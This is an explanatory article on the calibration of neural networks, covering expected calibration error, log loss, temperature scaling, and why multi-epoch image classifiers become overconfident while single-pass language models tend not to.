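# Single-pass training, repeated data and the calibration of neural networks

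## What do calibration, log loss and a single pass mean?

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model gives and how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that image classifiers of their time, which went through the same training images many times, gave probabilities well above their actual accuracy. Large language models see most of their training text once and tend to be better calibrated. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, link this better calibration to the single pass, which gives a model less opportunity to overfit its data. That is plausible, but language models also have different architectures from the older image classifiers and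 train on far more data, so the contrast alone does not establish the cause.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and chooses among K classes. Its last layer produces one number for each class, the logit, which can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

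Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and toad become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is the class with the highest probability, and that probability, here 0.67, is the model's confidence. Multiplying all three logits by five keeps the ranking the same but raises the confidence to 0.99. A network's confidence can therefore rise a lot while its predictions stay the same.

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. Calibration describes groups of predictions, since a single prediction is only right or wrong. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. Points for a perfectly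 calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and points for an overconfident model lie below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may involve very few predictions.

### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

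ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Take 100 predictions. The model makes 60 of them at confidence 0.9 and gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. It makes the other 40 at confidence 0.6 and gets 24 right, an accuracy of exactly 0.6 and no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Here 0.09 is also the difference between average confidence (0.78) and overall accuracy (0.69), because the only gap comes from overconfidence. Suppose instead that 30 of the 40 less confident predictions were right. The model would be underconfident on them by 0.15, and the ECE would rise to 0.15, but average confidence would exceed accuracy by only 0.03. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, a high ECE alone doesn't prove that a model is overconfident.

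A low ECE also doesn't prove that a model is useful. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of a set of ten pictures, with seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad. A model that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero.

ECE also depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an extreme example with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A predictor that gives label 1 a probability of 1/2 for both inputs has an ECE of zero. If each prediction moves very slightly towards its correct label, the exact ECE jumps to almost 1/2. With an odd number of equal-width bins, the measured ECE stays at zero because both predictions fall in the middle bin. With an even number, a bin boundary separates them and the measured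 ECE is almost 1/2.

Sampling noise also biases ECE upward. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model, drew samples of 200 predictions and computed ECE with the customary 15 bins. The estimates were systematically well above zero. In a bin with a dozen predictions, accuracy differs from confidence by chance, and because ECE takes absolute values, these differences add up instead of cancelling. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Larger samples support more bins, and bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width.

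The choice of bins matters more for small differences in ECE than for large ones. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of the confidence GPT-5.2 states in words on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, differs by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, because the stated values pile up at a few round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) found that binned ECE on pretrained image classifiers closely tracked a smoothed version that has no jumps. A drop in ECE from 16% to 1% is therefore very unlikely to be an artefact of binning, though a difference between 1% and 2% on test sets of different sizes may well be.

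### Log loss and its parts

Neural networks are usually trained on log loss rather than ECE. Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood (NLL) or cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 for a probability of 0.9, 0.693 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. It has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can make up most of the average.

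Expected log loss is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities. Suppose an event happens with probability q and the model gives it probability p. The expected loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope in p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is negative below p = q, zero at p = q and positive above it. For q = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.61 at p = 0.7, 0.76 at p = 0.9 and 1.39 at p = 0.99. A 50–50 forecast has an expected loss of 0.69, so it does better than the overconfident forecast of 0.9. With more than two classes, the excess over the minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and the stated distribution, which is zero only when the two are equal. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper when only the true distribution gives the best expected score.

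Miscalibration therefore raises log loss. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) imagine a language model that is right 60% of the time on the questions where its confidence is 70%. Moving probability away from its most probable answer on those questions would lower its loss, by about 0.02 per question if answers are counted only as right or wrong.

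Log loss also has other sources, however. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that the expected value of any strictly proper score splits into a term for miscalibration and terms for how informative the forecast is. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, write the split for log loss as

expected log loss = miscalibration + lost information + irreducible uncertainty

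Miscalibration is the average KL divergence between the probabilities the model gives and the observed frequencies of the outcomes when it gives those probabilities. Lost information is the information about the answer that the input contains but the model's output does not. Irreducible uncertainty is the randomness in the answer that remains even with perfect use of the input.

Their example has two equally common kinds of input. The event happens in 90% of cases of one kind and 10% of the other, and the predictor always predicts a probability of 1/2. The table compares it with two other predictors on the same data, one that exaggerates the difference between the two kinds and one that gives the true probabilities.

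| Probability given to the event | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Miscalibration | Lost information | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 always | 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| 0.999 or 0.001 | 90% | 0.099 | 0.692 | 0.367 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 90% | 0 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |

The constant predictor and the exaggerating one have practically the same log loss for opposite reasons. A rise in log loss on new data therefore does not by itself show that calibration has got worse, because the model may instead have become worse at distinguishing the classes. Miscalibration and the rest of the loss, which Berta and colleagues call refinement error, can even move in opposite directions. They tracked both during the training of an image classifier and found that the two reached their lowest points at different times, and that total loss was lowest when neither was at its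 minimum.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is an easy way to remove part of the miscalibration after training. It divides all logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Practitioners choose the T that minimises log loss on data the network did not train on. Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) point out in *Calibration of Neural Networks* that the training data is unsuitable because a network's outputs on examples it has trained on are distributed differently from its outputs on unseen ones.

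In the table, dividing the exaggerating predictor's logits by a temperature of about 3.1 turns it into the correct predictor and halves its log loss. No temperature helps the constant predictor, because its two logits are equal and stay equal when divided by the same number.

Guo and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour pictures in 100 classes. ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26% and log loss from 1.50 to 1.04, while the error rate stayed at 27.83%. So about 30% of this network's log loss on new images was miscalibration that adjusting one number could correct. Berta and colleagues show that the miscalibration term equals the loss that the best possible relabelling of the model's outputs would remove. The drop is a minimum estimate of that term because temperature scaling searches only a narrow family of relabellings.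 It moves every confidence in the same direction, so it can't fully correct a model that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

### Epochs, held-out data and overfitting

Training consists of many small updates. For each one, the training program computes the log loss on a batch of examples and shifts the network's weights in the direction that lowers it. An epoch is one complete pass through the dataset. Multi-epoch training makes more than one pass. For example, Berta and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 300 epochs. Single-pass training uses each example once, so every update uses fresh data.

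Held-out data are examples that researchers keep out of training to measure how the model does on new cases. Overfitting is improvement on the training data that fails to carry over to held-out data. Log-loss overfitting occurs when log loss rises on held-out data while it keeps falling on the training data, which can happen even while held-out accuracy is steady or improving. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's error on held-out data and on its training data. The calibration generalization gap is the same difference for ECE. For example, a network with an ECE of 0.01 on its training data and 0.09 on held-out data has a calibration generalization gap of 0.08. A gap near zero means only that calibration is about the same on both sets, and it may be bad on both.

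### Language models as classifiers

All of this applies to language models, because next-token prediction is classification. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the classes are all the tokens the model can produce, called its vocabulary. At each position in a text, the model computes one logit per token, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The training loss is the sum of the log losses at all positions. A base model is a language model that has had this pretraining but no later fine-tuning.

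*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that this objective naturally favours calibration, because minimising the expected log loss means bringing the model's distribution as close as possible to that of the data. This is correct for the expected loss, but image classifiers are commonly trained on log loss too, including the overconfident ones. An optimiser can directly lower only the loss on a finite set of examples, and if each input has a single recorded label, that loss is lowest when the model gives every recorded label a probability of 1. So the choice of loss function alone cannot explain why the two kinds of model turned out differently.

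With so many classes, it also matters which probabilities are checked. ECE measures calibration only for the model's top answer. Suppose that whenever a model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three tokens, they follow 70%, 0% and 30% of the time. The top answer is perfectly calibrated, but the other two probabilities are wrong. This may be a minor defect in an image classifier. But a language model usually writes by sampling from the whole distribution, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Full-ECE*, so errors in the lower-ranked tokens affect the text it produces.

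Calibration can hardly be checked for each token separately, because most tokens are too rare. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, Liu and colleagues found that 30% of the vocabulary never occurred and another 41% occurred at most ten times. Their alternative, Full-ECE, pools the probabilities of all tokens into common bins and compares them with how often those tokens come next. For example, tokens given a probability of about 0.05 should be the next token about 5% of the time. Pooling makes the measure far less sensitive to the number of bins, but it lets errors on different tokens cancel within a bin.

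Next-token probabilities can also differ from confidence in an answer. In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single letter, and so a single token, and its probability is the model's confidence in that answer. An open question can have several replies with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so Nakkiran and colleagues add up the probabilities of all such replies before they compare confidence with accuracy. Good calibration on a multiple-choice test is evidence about a few tokens at one position in the text, and a model can have it while its probabilities for longer answers are poorly calibrated.

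## Why did image classifiers trained for many epochs become overconfident?

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. By 2017 this was no longer true of the networks in common use, although some later vision models are well calibrated again. Guo and colleagues used the small pictures of CIFAR-100 to compare LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with the 110-layer classifier from the temperature-scaling example above. The larger network is a ResNet, which has shortcut connections that carry signals past some of the layers.

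| Network | Test error | ECE | Log loss | Log loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 44.92% | 4.85% | 1.664 | 1.656 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.498 | 1.044 |

The ResNet made far fewer mistakes than LeNet, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. Temperature scaling lowered the ResNet's log loss but hardly changed LeNet's, so very little of LeNet's loss came from overconfidence.

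An overconfident network's ECE can't exceed its error rate, and it reaches that limit when the network gives every answer a confidence of 1. LeNet's ECE was 11% of its error rate and the ResNet's was 59%. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with only ten classes, the shares were 19% and 74%. Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested, on images and on text, had an ECE of roughly 4% to 10%. The ECE was below 1% only on a set of house numbers and a set of news articles. The limit helps to explain these two exceptions, because the networks' error rates there were only 2% and 3%.

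To find out what had changed between the older and the newer designs, they varied one feature at a time:

- **Depth and width.** ECE rose substantially as they added layers to a ResNet, and also as they added filters to each layer of a 14-layer one. Even the smallest of these networks was somewhat miscalibrated.
- **Batch normalization.** This technique standardises the values inside the network over each batch of examples. Adding it to a six-layer network made accuracy slightly better and calibration worse, at high and low learning rates alike.
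- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on the squared size of the weights. A 110-layer ResNet had a higher ECE when it trained with less of it. Practice had moved in that direction, and the best models of 2015 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier years.

Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality" for these features, but they suggest that deep, wide and lightly regularised networks share the ability to fit the training set almost completely. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can lower its training log loss only by raising its confidence. They found it hard to say how the effect arises with batch normalization.

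### Test error falls while test log loss rises

Their best evidence for this suggestion is a training curve for a 110-layer ResNet that skipped randomly chosen layers during training on CIFAR-100. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, fell by a factor of ten at epoch 250 and again at epoch 375. Test error and test log loss both fell immediately after the first drop. Log loss then climbed for the rest of training, while test error fell further, from 29% to 27%.

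Test error can fall while log loss rises, because error depends only on which class the network ranks first, while log loss depends on the probability it gives the true class. Suppose a network at first classifies 71 of 100 test images correctly, giving the true class a probability of 0.8 on those 71 and 0.15 on the other 29. Its average log loss is 0.71. Later it gets 73 right and gives the true class 0.97 on them, but only 0.01 on the remaining 27. Accuracy has risen by two points, but log loss has risen to 1.27. The loss on a correct answer at probability 0.8 is only 0.22, so greater confidence can reduce it by at most that much, while the loss on a wrong answer can grow without limit.

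The network probably did not become worse at telling the classes apart. Its error was falling, and temperature scaling reduced the finished network's log loss from 1.12 to 0.86. When Guo and colleagues refitted the temperature during training, the best value rose throughout, as the network's probabilities became increasingly concentrated on one class.

### The rise comes from the misclassified images

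In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. The learning rate was 0.1 for the first 150 epochs, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100. They separated the images the network got right from those it got wrong. A curve of average loss combines the two groups, so it doesn't show which images are responsible for its shape.

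Training log loss fell more or less steadily. Test log loss rose markedly after epoch 150, when the learning rate first dropped, and test ECE rose with it. The whole increase in test log loss came from misclassified images, while log loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The predicted probabilities became more concentrated in both groups, so the network was growing more confident whether or not its first choice was right.

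At the end of training the network's error rate was 4.95% and its ECE was 4.35%, close to the 4.95% it would have had if every prediction had been made with full confidence. It made 96% of its test predictions with a confidence of at least 0.99, and 96.7% of those were correct. On 10,000 test images, that leaves about 315 high-confidence mistakes, nearly two thirds of the total. Rescaling with a temperature of 2.5 cut the test log loss from 0.41 to 0.20, so about half of the loss came from overconfidence that temperature scaling could remove.

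In the meantime, the optimiser was raising the same network's confidence on its training images. Mukhoti and colleagues sorted these images into 25 confidence bins at four points in training, and found more and more of them in the top bin, which covers confidences above 0.96. By epoch 300 the network classified every training image correctly, but images were still moving into the top bin at epoch 350.

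### Why training keeps enlarging the logits

Most image datasets record a single class for each picture (a one-hot label), so training log loss is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of 1. If the network gives it a probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's logit is p − 1. This is negative whenever p is below 1, so gradient descent always pushes the logit up. Softmax reaches p = 1 only if the gap between the true class's logit and the others is infinite, so even a correct prediction has some loss, which training can reduce by widening the gap.

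The easiest way to widen all the gaps at once is to enlarge the last layer's weights. In a problem with two classes, the margin m is the true class's logit minus the other's, and the log loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The table shows how enlarging these weights affects a training image that the network gets right, with a margin of 2, and a test image that it gets wrong, with a margin of −1.

| Weights multiplied by | Confidence on the training image | Its log loss | Confidence on the test image | Its log loss |
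|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.98 | 4.02 |

The predicted classes are the same in every row. Multiplying the weights by four makes the training loss almost 400 times smaller and the loss on the test image three times larger. A misclassified training image would limit how large the weights grow, because its loss would rise too. If every training image is classified correctly, larger weights always give a lower training loss.

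Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved what follows for a linear classifier whose training examples a straight boundary can separate without error. After t steps of gradient descent the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is a fixed vector pointing in the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin, and ρ(t) is a remainder that grows far more slowly than log t. The direction of the weights settles down, and their length grows for ever. Training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Validation loss grows like log t if the final boundary misclassifies even one validation example.

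The theorem covers linear classifiers and a few special cases of deep networks, but Soudry and colleagues measured the same pattern in an ordinary convolutional network. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without weight decay.

| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training log loss | Training error | Validation log loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
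| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The last-layer weights doubled in length and validation log loss more than doubled, while validation error fell by over a quarter. Soudry and colleagues conclude that the rise in validation loss "does not actually represent the model getting worse", and they advise practitioners to use validation error to decide when to stop training. This is good advice for someone who needs only the predicted class, but it gives anyone who uses the probabilities a steadily worse model.

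Validation loss was already rising at epoch 200, when the network still misclassified 0.6% of its training images, so a network can become overconfident without fitting its training data perfectly. The remaining training mistakes limit the size of the logits, but only to a level of confidence that suits an error rate of 0.6%, and the error rate on new images was 11%. Temperature scaling works because it rescales the logits using images that the network did not train on.

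Berta and colleagues derive exactly how the direction and length of the weight vector affect error and calibration in a simple case, a linear classifier for two classes of inputs that each follow a Gaussian distribution. The direction alone determines the error rate. For a given direction, the classifier is perfectly calibrated at only one length, which is greater when the direction is more accurate. Training does not necessarily stop at that length, and the classifier is overconfident if the vector is longer and underconfident if it is shorter.

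*No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that growing logit margins make confidence more extreme but do not by themselves imply poorer calibration. They increase ECE when predictions are already overconfident and accuracy doesn't rise to match. On the training set accuracy does rise to match, and a network that classifies every training image correctly with confidence near 1 is almost perfectly calibrated there. In an example from *ESD* (Yoon, Tee and colleagues, 2023), ECE on the training set approached zero during training on log loss, while ECE on the test set rose. The overconfidence is therefore a calibration generalization gap.

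Among networks trained for many epochs, the size of this gap depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight updates. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, trained small networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. With the Muon optimiser, margins on the training images were unusually large and training ECE fell nearly to zero, but the network was severely overconfident on test images. With other optimisers, test ECE worsened in only some of the runs.

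### Weight decay and focal loss as tests

If growing logits cause the overconfidence, then limiting their growth should improve calibration even when the data, architecture and number of epochs stay the same. Weight decay does this directly by penalising large weights. In the experiment with the 110-layer ResNet, Guo and colleagues found that calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. This is expected if growing logits are the cause, because accuracy depends on the direction of the weights, while confidence also depends on their length. The test is not clean, however, because weight decay acts on every layer, and in a network with batch normalization the size of the weights in the earlier layers has no simple relation to the size of the logits.

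Focal loss is a more selective intervention. Mukhoti and colleagues replaced the log loss −log p with

−(1 − p)^γ log p

where p is again the probability of the true class and γ is a number that the experimenter chooses. The extra factor is close to 1 for an image on which the network does badly and close to 0 for one on which it is already confident. With γ = 3 and p = 0.9, the slope with respect to the last-layer weights is about 260 times smaller than under log loss. At p = 0.1 it is about 1.3 times larger. Training thus concentrates on the difficult images and almost stops pushing up the confidence of the easy ones.

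The table compares the two losses after equally long training. For focal loss, the experimenters used γ = 5 on images where p was below 0.2 and γ = 3 on the rest. The last column gives the temperature that minimized ECE on validation data. A value near 1 means the network needed little correction.

| Data and network | Training loss | Test error | ECE | Test log loss | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
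| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | log loss | 4.95% | 4.35% | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| | focal loss | 4.98% | 1.55% | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | log loss | 23.30% | 17.52% | 1.54 | 2.1 |
| | focal loss | 23.22% | 4.50% | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | log loss | 49.81% | 15.32% | 2.33 | 1.4 |
| | focal loss | 49.06% | 1.76% | 2.05 | 1.0 |
| Film reviews, Tree-LSTM | log loss | 12.85% | 7.37% | 0.50 | 1.8 |
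| | focal loss | 12.80% | 9.19% | 0.49 | 0.7 |

Focal loss reduced ECE by between 64% and 89% on the three image datasets and hardly changed error. The networks trained with focal loss even had a lower test log loss than the ones trained on log loss. The changes in the weights also fit the explanation. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer weights were at first larger under focal loss, but between epochs 150 and 250 they became larger under log loss. In the same period, the network trained on log loss became miscalibrated.

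Mukhoti and colleagues also compared log loss and focal loss on a logistic regression with only two weights, without batch normalization or weight decay. Both losses led to the same decision boundary, but log loss gave much larger weights. The model trained with log loss almost always had a confidence above 0.9 when it was wrong, while the one trained with focal loss was far less confident in its mistakes. They had flipped 10% of the labels, so no boundary could fit the training data perfectly and the weights could not grow without limit. The comparison therefore illustrates that confidence can change while the boundary stays the same, but not the endless weight growth that separable data produces.

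Focal loss is weaker evidence about the cause of overconfidence than its results suggest, because it isn't a proper loss in general. If the true probability of a class is 0.9, log loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.9 and focal loss at a less extreme one. Focal loss may therefore work partly by adding a bias towards low confidence that happens to offset the overconfidence. The results on film reviews fit this explanation, since the best temperature for the network trained with focal loss was below 1, which means that it had become underconfident, and its ECE was higher than with log loss. Focal loss also improved something other than the size of the logits, which is all that a single temperature can change. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-50 trained with log loss still had a log loss of 1.07 after temperature scaling, against 0.88 for the one trained with focal loss.

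Such remedies have had mixed results elsewhere. *h-calibration* (2025) describes overfitting as a "hypothesised or empirically observed" cause of overconfidence, and cites several papers in which regularisation and similar changes to training failed to help. It also warns that such changes can lower accuracy. They did not do so in the image experiments above, but focal loss raised the error rate on a collection of newsgroup posts from 26.7% to 28.0%.

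### Early stopping

Early stopping ends training before the logits have grown too large. Mukhoti and colleagues reviewed their 350-epoch run on CIFAR-10 with log loss and selected the epochs that did best on validation data by three measures.

| Epoch chosen for | Epoch | Test error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation ECE | 151 | 7.34% | 1.69% |
| Lowest validation log loss | 153 | 6.69% | 2.28% |
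| Lowest validation error | 344 | 5.00% | 4.46% |
| No early stopping | 350 | 4.95% | 4.35% |

Stopping at epoch 151 cut ECE by more than half, but the network made 48% more mistakes at that point than at the end of training. The later epochs improved the ranking of the classes but also inflated the confidence, so no stopping point gave both the best accuracy and the best calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues think some image classifiers are badly calibrated because their developers watch the test error and often keep training while the test loss rises, whereas developers of language models stop before it does.

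Berta and colleagues propose a way to avoid the trade-off. After each epoch, they fit a temperature on the validation set and record the remaining log loss. They keep the network from the epoch where this loss is lowest and apply temperature scaling to it. This rule usually selects a later epoch than ordinary early stopping because it doesn't penalise overconfidence that temperature scaling can correct. On three image datasets, it gave a lower test log loss than stopping at the lowest validation loss and then applying temperature scaling. They also found that the learning-rate schedule and the strength of regularisation changed how calibration error developed during training.

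Early stopping also has mathematical support. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied a linear classifier with at least as many dimensions as training examples and with partly random labels. Such a classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, even though no boundary separates the classes in the population. If gradient descent runs to convergence, log loss on new data grows without limit and calibration error stays above a fixed level. With a well-chosen stopping point, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows. The proof uses the true weights to choose that point, so it shows that a good stopping point exists but not how to find it in practice.

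Wu and colleagues also connect early stopping with weight decay. In a broad class of problems that includes logistic regression, each stopping time corresponds to some strength of penalty on the weights. The early-stopped and penalized weights differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. In their simulation, with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, classification error rose along with log loss when training went on too long, whereas the ResNets' classification error kept falling.

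The early-stopping results also show that the number of epochs does not by itself predict how overconfident a network will be. At epoch 151, the CIFAR-10 network had already gone through its training images about 150 times, but its ECE was only 1.69%. It became overconfident after the learning rate dropped and it began to fit those images much more closely, which repetition had made possible.

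## Why might seeing each example only once prevent overconfidence?

In single-pass training, the CIFAR-10 network would never see an image twice. Aitchison (2024) argues in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* that this removes the cause of overconfidence. Training on fresh examples lowers the expected log loss on new data, so nothing systematically pushes confidence above the level the data justify. The argument is purely mathematical and depends on an independence condition that a second pass breaks.

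### From training loss to expected test loss

Let Q_w(y | x) be the probability that a network with weights w gives to label y for input x. On a fixed dataset of N examples, training minimises

L_train(w) = −(1/N) Σ log Q_w(y_i | x_i)

If no input occurs twice, a flexible enough network minimises this loss by giving every recorded label a probability of 1, even if the labels are partly random. Aitchison calls this disappearance of all uncertainty on the training inputs overfitting.

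The loss that matters to a user is the expected loss on a new example,

L(w) = −E[log Q_w(y | x)]

where the expectation is over the true distribution of inputs and labels. A label that occurs 70% of the time now calls for a prediction of 0.7 rather than 1. Nobody can compute L(w), because nobody knows the true distribution, but each fresh example is a sample from it. Let w_t be the weights just before update t. The loss on a batch of B fresh examples is

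L_batch(w_t) = −(1/B) Σ log Q_{w_t}(y_i | x_i)

The weights w_t depend only on earlier batches. If all examples are independent draws, the new batch is therefore independent of w_t, and its average loss equals the expected test loss at those weights:

E[L_batch(w_t) | w_t] = L(w_t)

When each example is seen only once, the gradient on a batch equals, on average, the gradient of the expected test loss, so the average update moves the weights in the direction that lowers that loss. A single batch may push them in a somewhat wrong direction, but these errors don't consistently raise the model's confidence. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent approaches a minimum of the expected test loss, though perhaps only a local one.

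In a second pass, the weights already depend on the labels in the batch, so the loss on the batch is typically lower than the loss on new data, and its gradient favours fitting those particular labels. Aitchison also explains the difference in terms of sampling. Examples repeat from the second epoch on, whereas draws from the true distribution would rarely repeat one.

Aitchison set out to explain why developers of large language models seldom use Bayesian methods, which average the predictions of many models compatible with the data. These methods can reduce overconfidence after multi-epoch training. Aitchison shows that the ideal Bayesian average minimises the expected test loss, given what can be inferred about the true distribution from a finite dataset. Single-pass training optimises the same loss directly, so Aitchison sees no reason to expect Bayesian methods to give better calibration.

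### Earlier versions of the argument

The central idea is much older. In *On-line Learning for Very Large Datasets*, Bottou and LeCun (2005) showed that when the supply of training samples is practically unlimited, a well-designed algorithm that processes examples as they arrive converges to the minimum of the expected cost as fast as any algorithm that works on the whole batch.

Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, applied similar reasoning to language models when multi-epoch training was normal. According to the paper, GPT had trained for 100 epochs and BERT for 40. Komatsuzaki points out that training for ten epochs is roughly the same as making one pass through ten shuffled copies of the dataset. Real text would almost never contain such copies, and Komatsuzaki calls this mismatch a primary cause of overfitting. The paper adds that a single pass makes the test loss easy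 to estimate during training. The model has not yet trained on the examples in each new batch, so the average training loss over the last few batches is a good estimate of the test loss.

Komatsuzaki trained a language model with 45 million parameters for 65,000 updates, either for ten epochs on 45 million tokens or for one epoch on 450 million. The single-pass model needed 20,000 updates to match the best test loss of the multi-epoch runs, and it showed no overfitting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, only slowed the single-pass model's training. These results fit the claim about expected loss, but Komatsuzaki did not measure calibration.

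### A worked example

A small constructed example shows how repetition can produce overconfidence. Every label is positive with probability 0.7, whatever the input. The best prediction is therefore always 0.7, with an expected log loss of 0.61. The model computes the logit of example i as

z_i = b + v_i

where b is a weight that all examples share and v_i is a private weight that affects only example i. The private weights represent a large network's ability to memorise individual examples. All weights start at zero, so the logit of a new example is simply b.

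In a single pass, the model makes each prediction before the example's private weight has changed. The probability of a positive label is then σ(b) = 1/(1 + e^(−b)). The slope of the log loss with respect to b is σ(b) − 1 for a positive example and σ(b) for a negative one, which gives an average of

0.7 × (σ(b) − 1) + 0.3 × σ(b) = σ(b) − 0.7

This is zero when σ(b) = 0.7, or b = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. With enough fresh data and a small learning rate, b approaches this value and the model becomes calibrated. Each private weight also changes once, but the model never uses it again.

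In a second pass, the model does use the private weights. Suppose that b was 0.85 throughout the first pass and that the private weights have a learning rate of 1. After one update each, these weights are 0.3 for positive examples and −0.7 for negative ones. The model now predicts a positive label with probability 0.76 on the positive examples and 0.54 on the negative ones. Its loss is 0.42 on the training examples but still 0.61 on new examples. The average slope with respect to b has also changed from zero to about −0.008, so the second pass begins to increase b.

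Now suppose that the model trains for many epochs on 1,000 examples, of which 700 are positive and 300 negative. The private weights make it possible to classify all of them correctly, so the training data are separable. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches the maximum-margin direction. To find it, one looks for the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. For a shared weight b between −1 and 1, a positive example needs a private weight of 1 − b and a negative one needs −1 − b. The squared length of the whole vector is

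b² + 700(1 − b)² + 300(1 + b)²

Its slope is 2,002b − 800, so it is smallest at b ≈ 0.40, where the slope is zero. A positive b reduces the private weights that 700 examples need but enlarges those that the other 300 need.

When the training logits reach 10 and −10 along this direction, the shared weight is therefore 4.

| | Single pass with enough fresh data | Many epochs on 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
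| Shared weight | 0.85 | 4 |
| Private weight of a positive training example | not used again | 6 |
| Private weight of a negative training example | not used again | −14 |
| Confidence on a new example | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy on new examples | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ECE on new examples | 0 | 0.28 |
| Log loss on new examples | 0.61 | 1.22 |

The multi-epoch model memorises the training labels with its private weights, but the shared weight also grows, which makes the model overconfident on new examples. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so the increase in log loss comes entirely from miscalibration. Dividing the logit of 4 by a temperature of 4.7 would remove this miscalibration.

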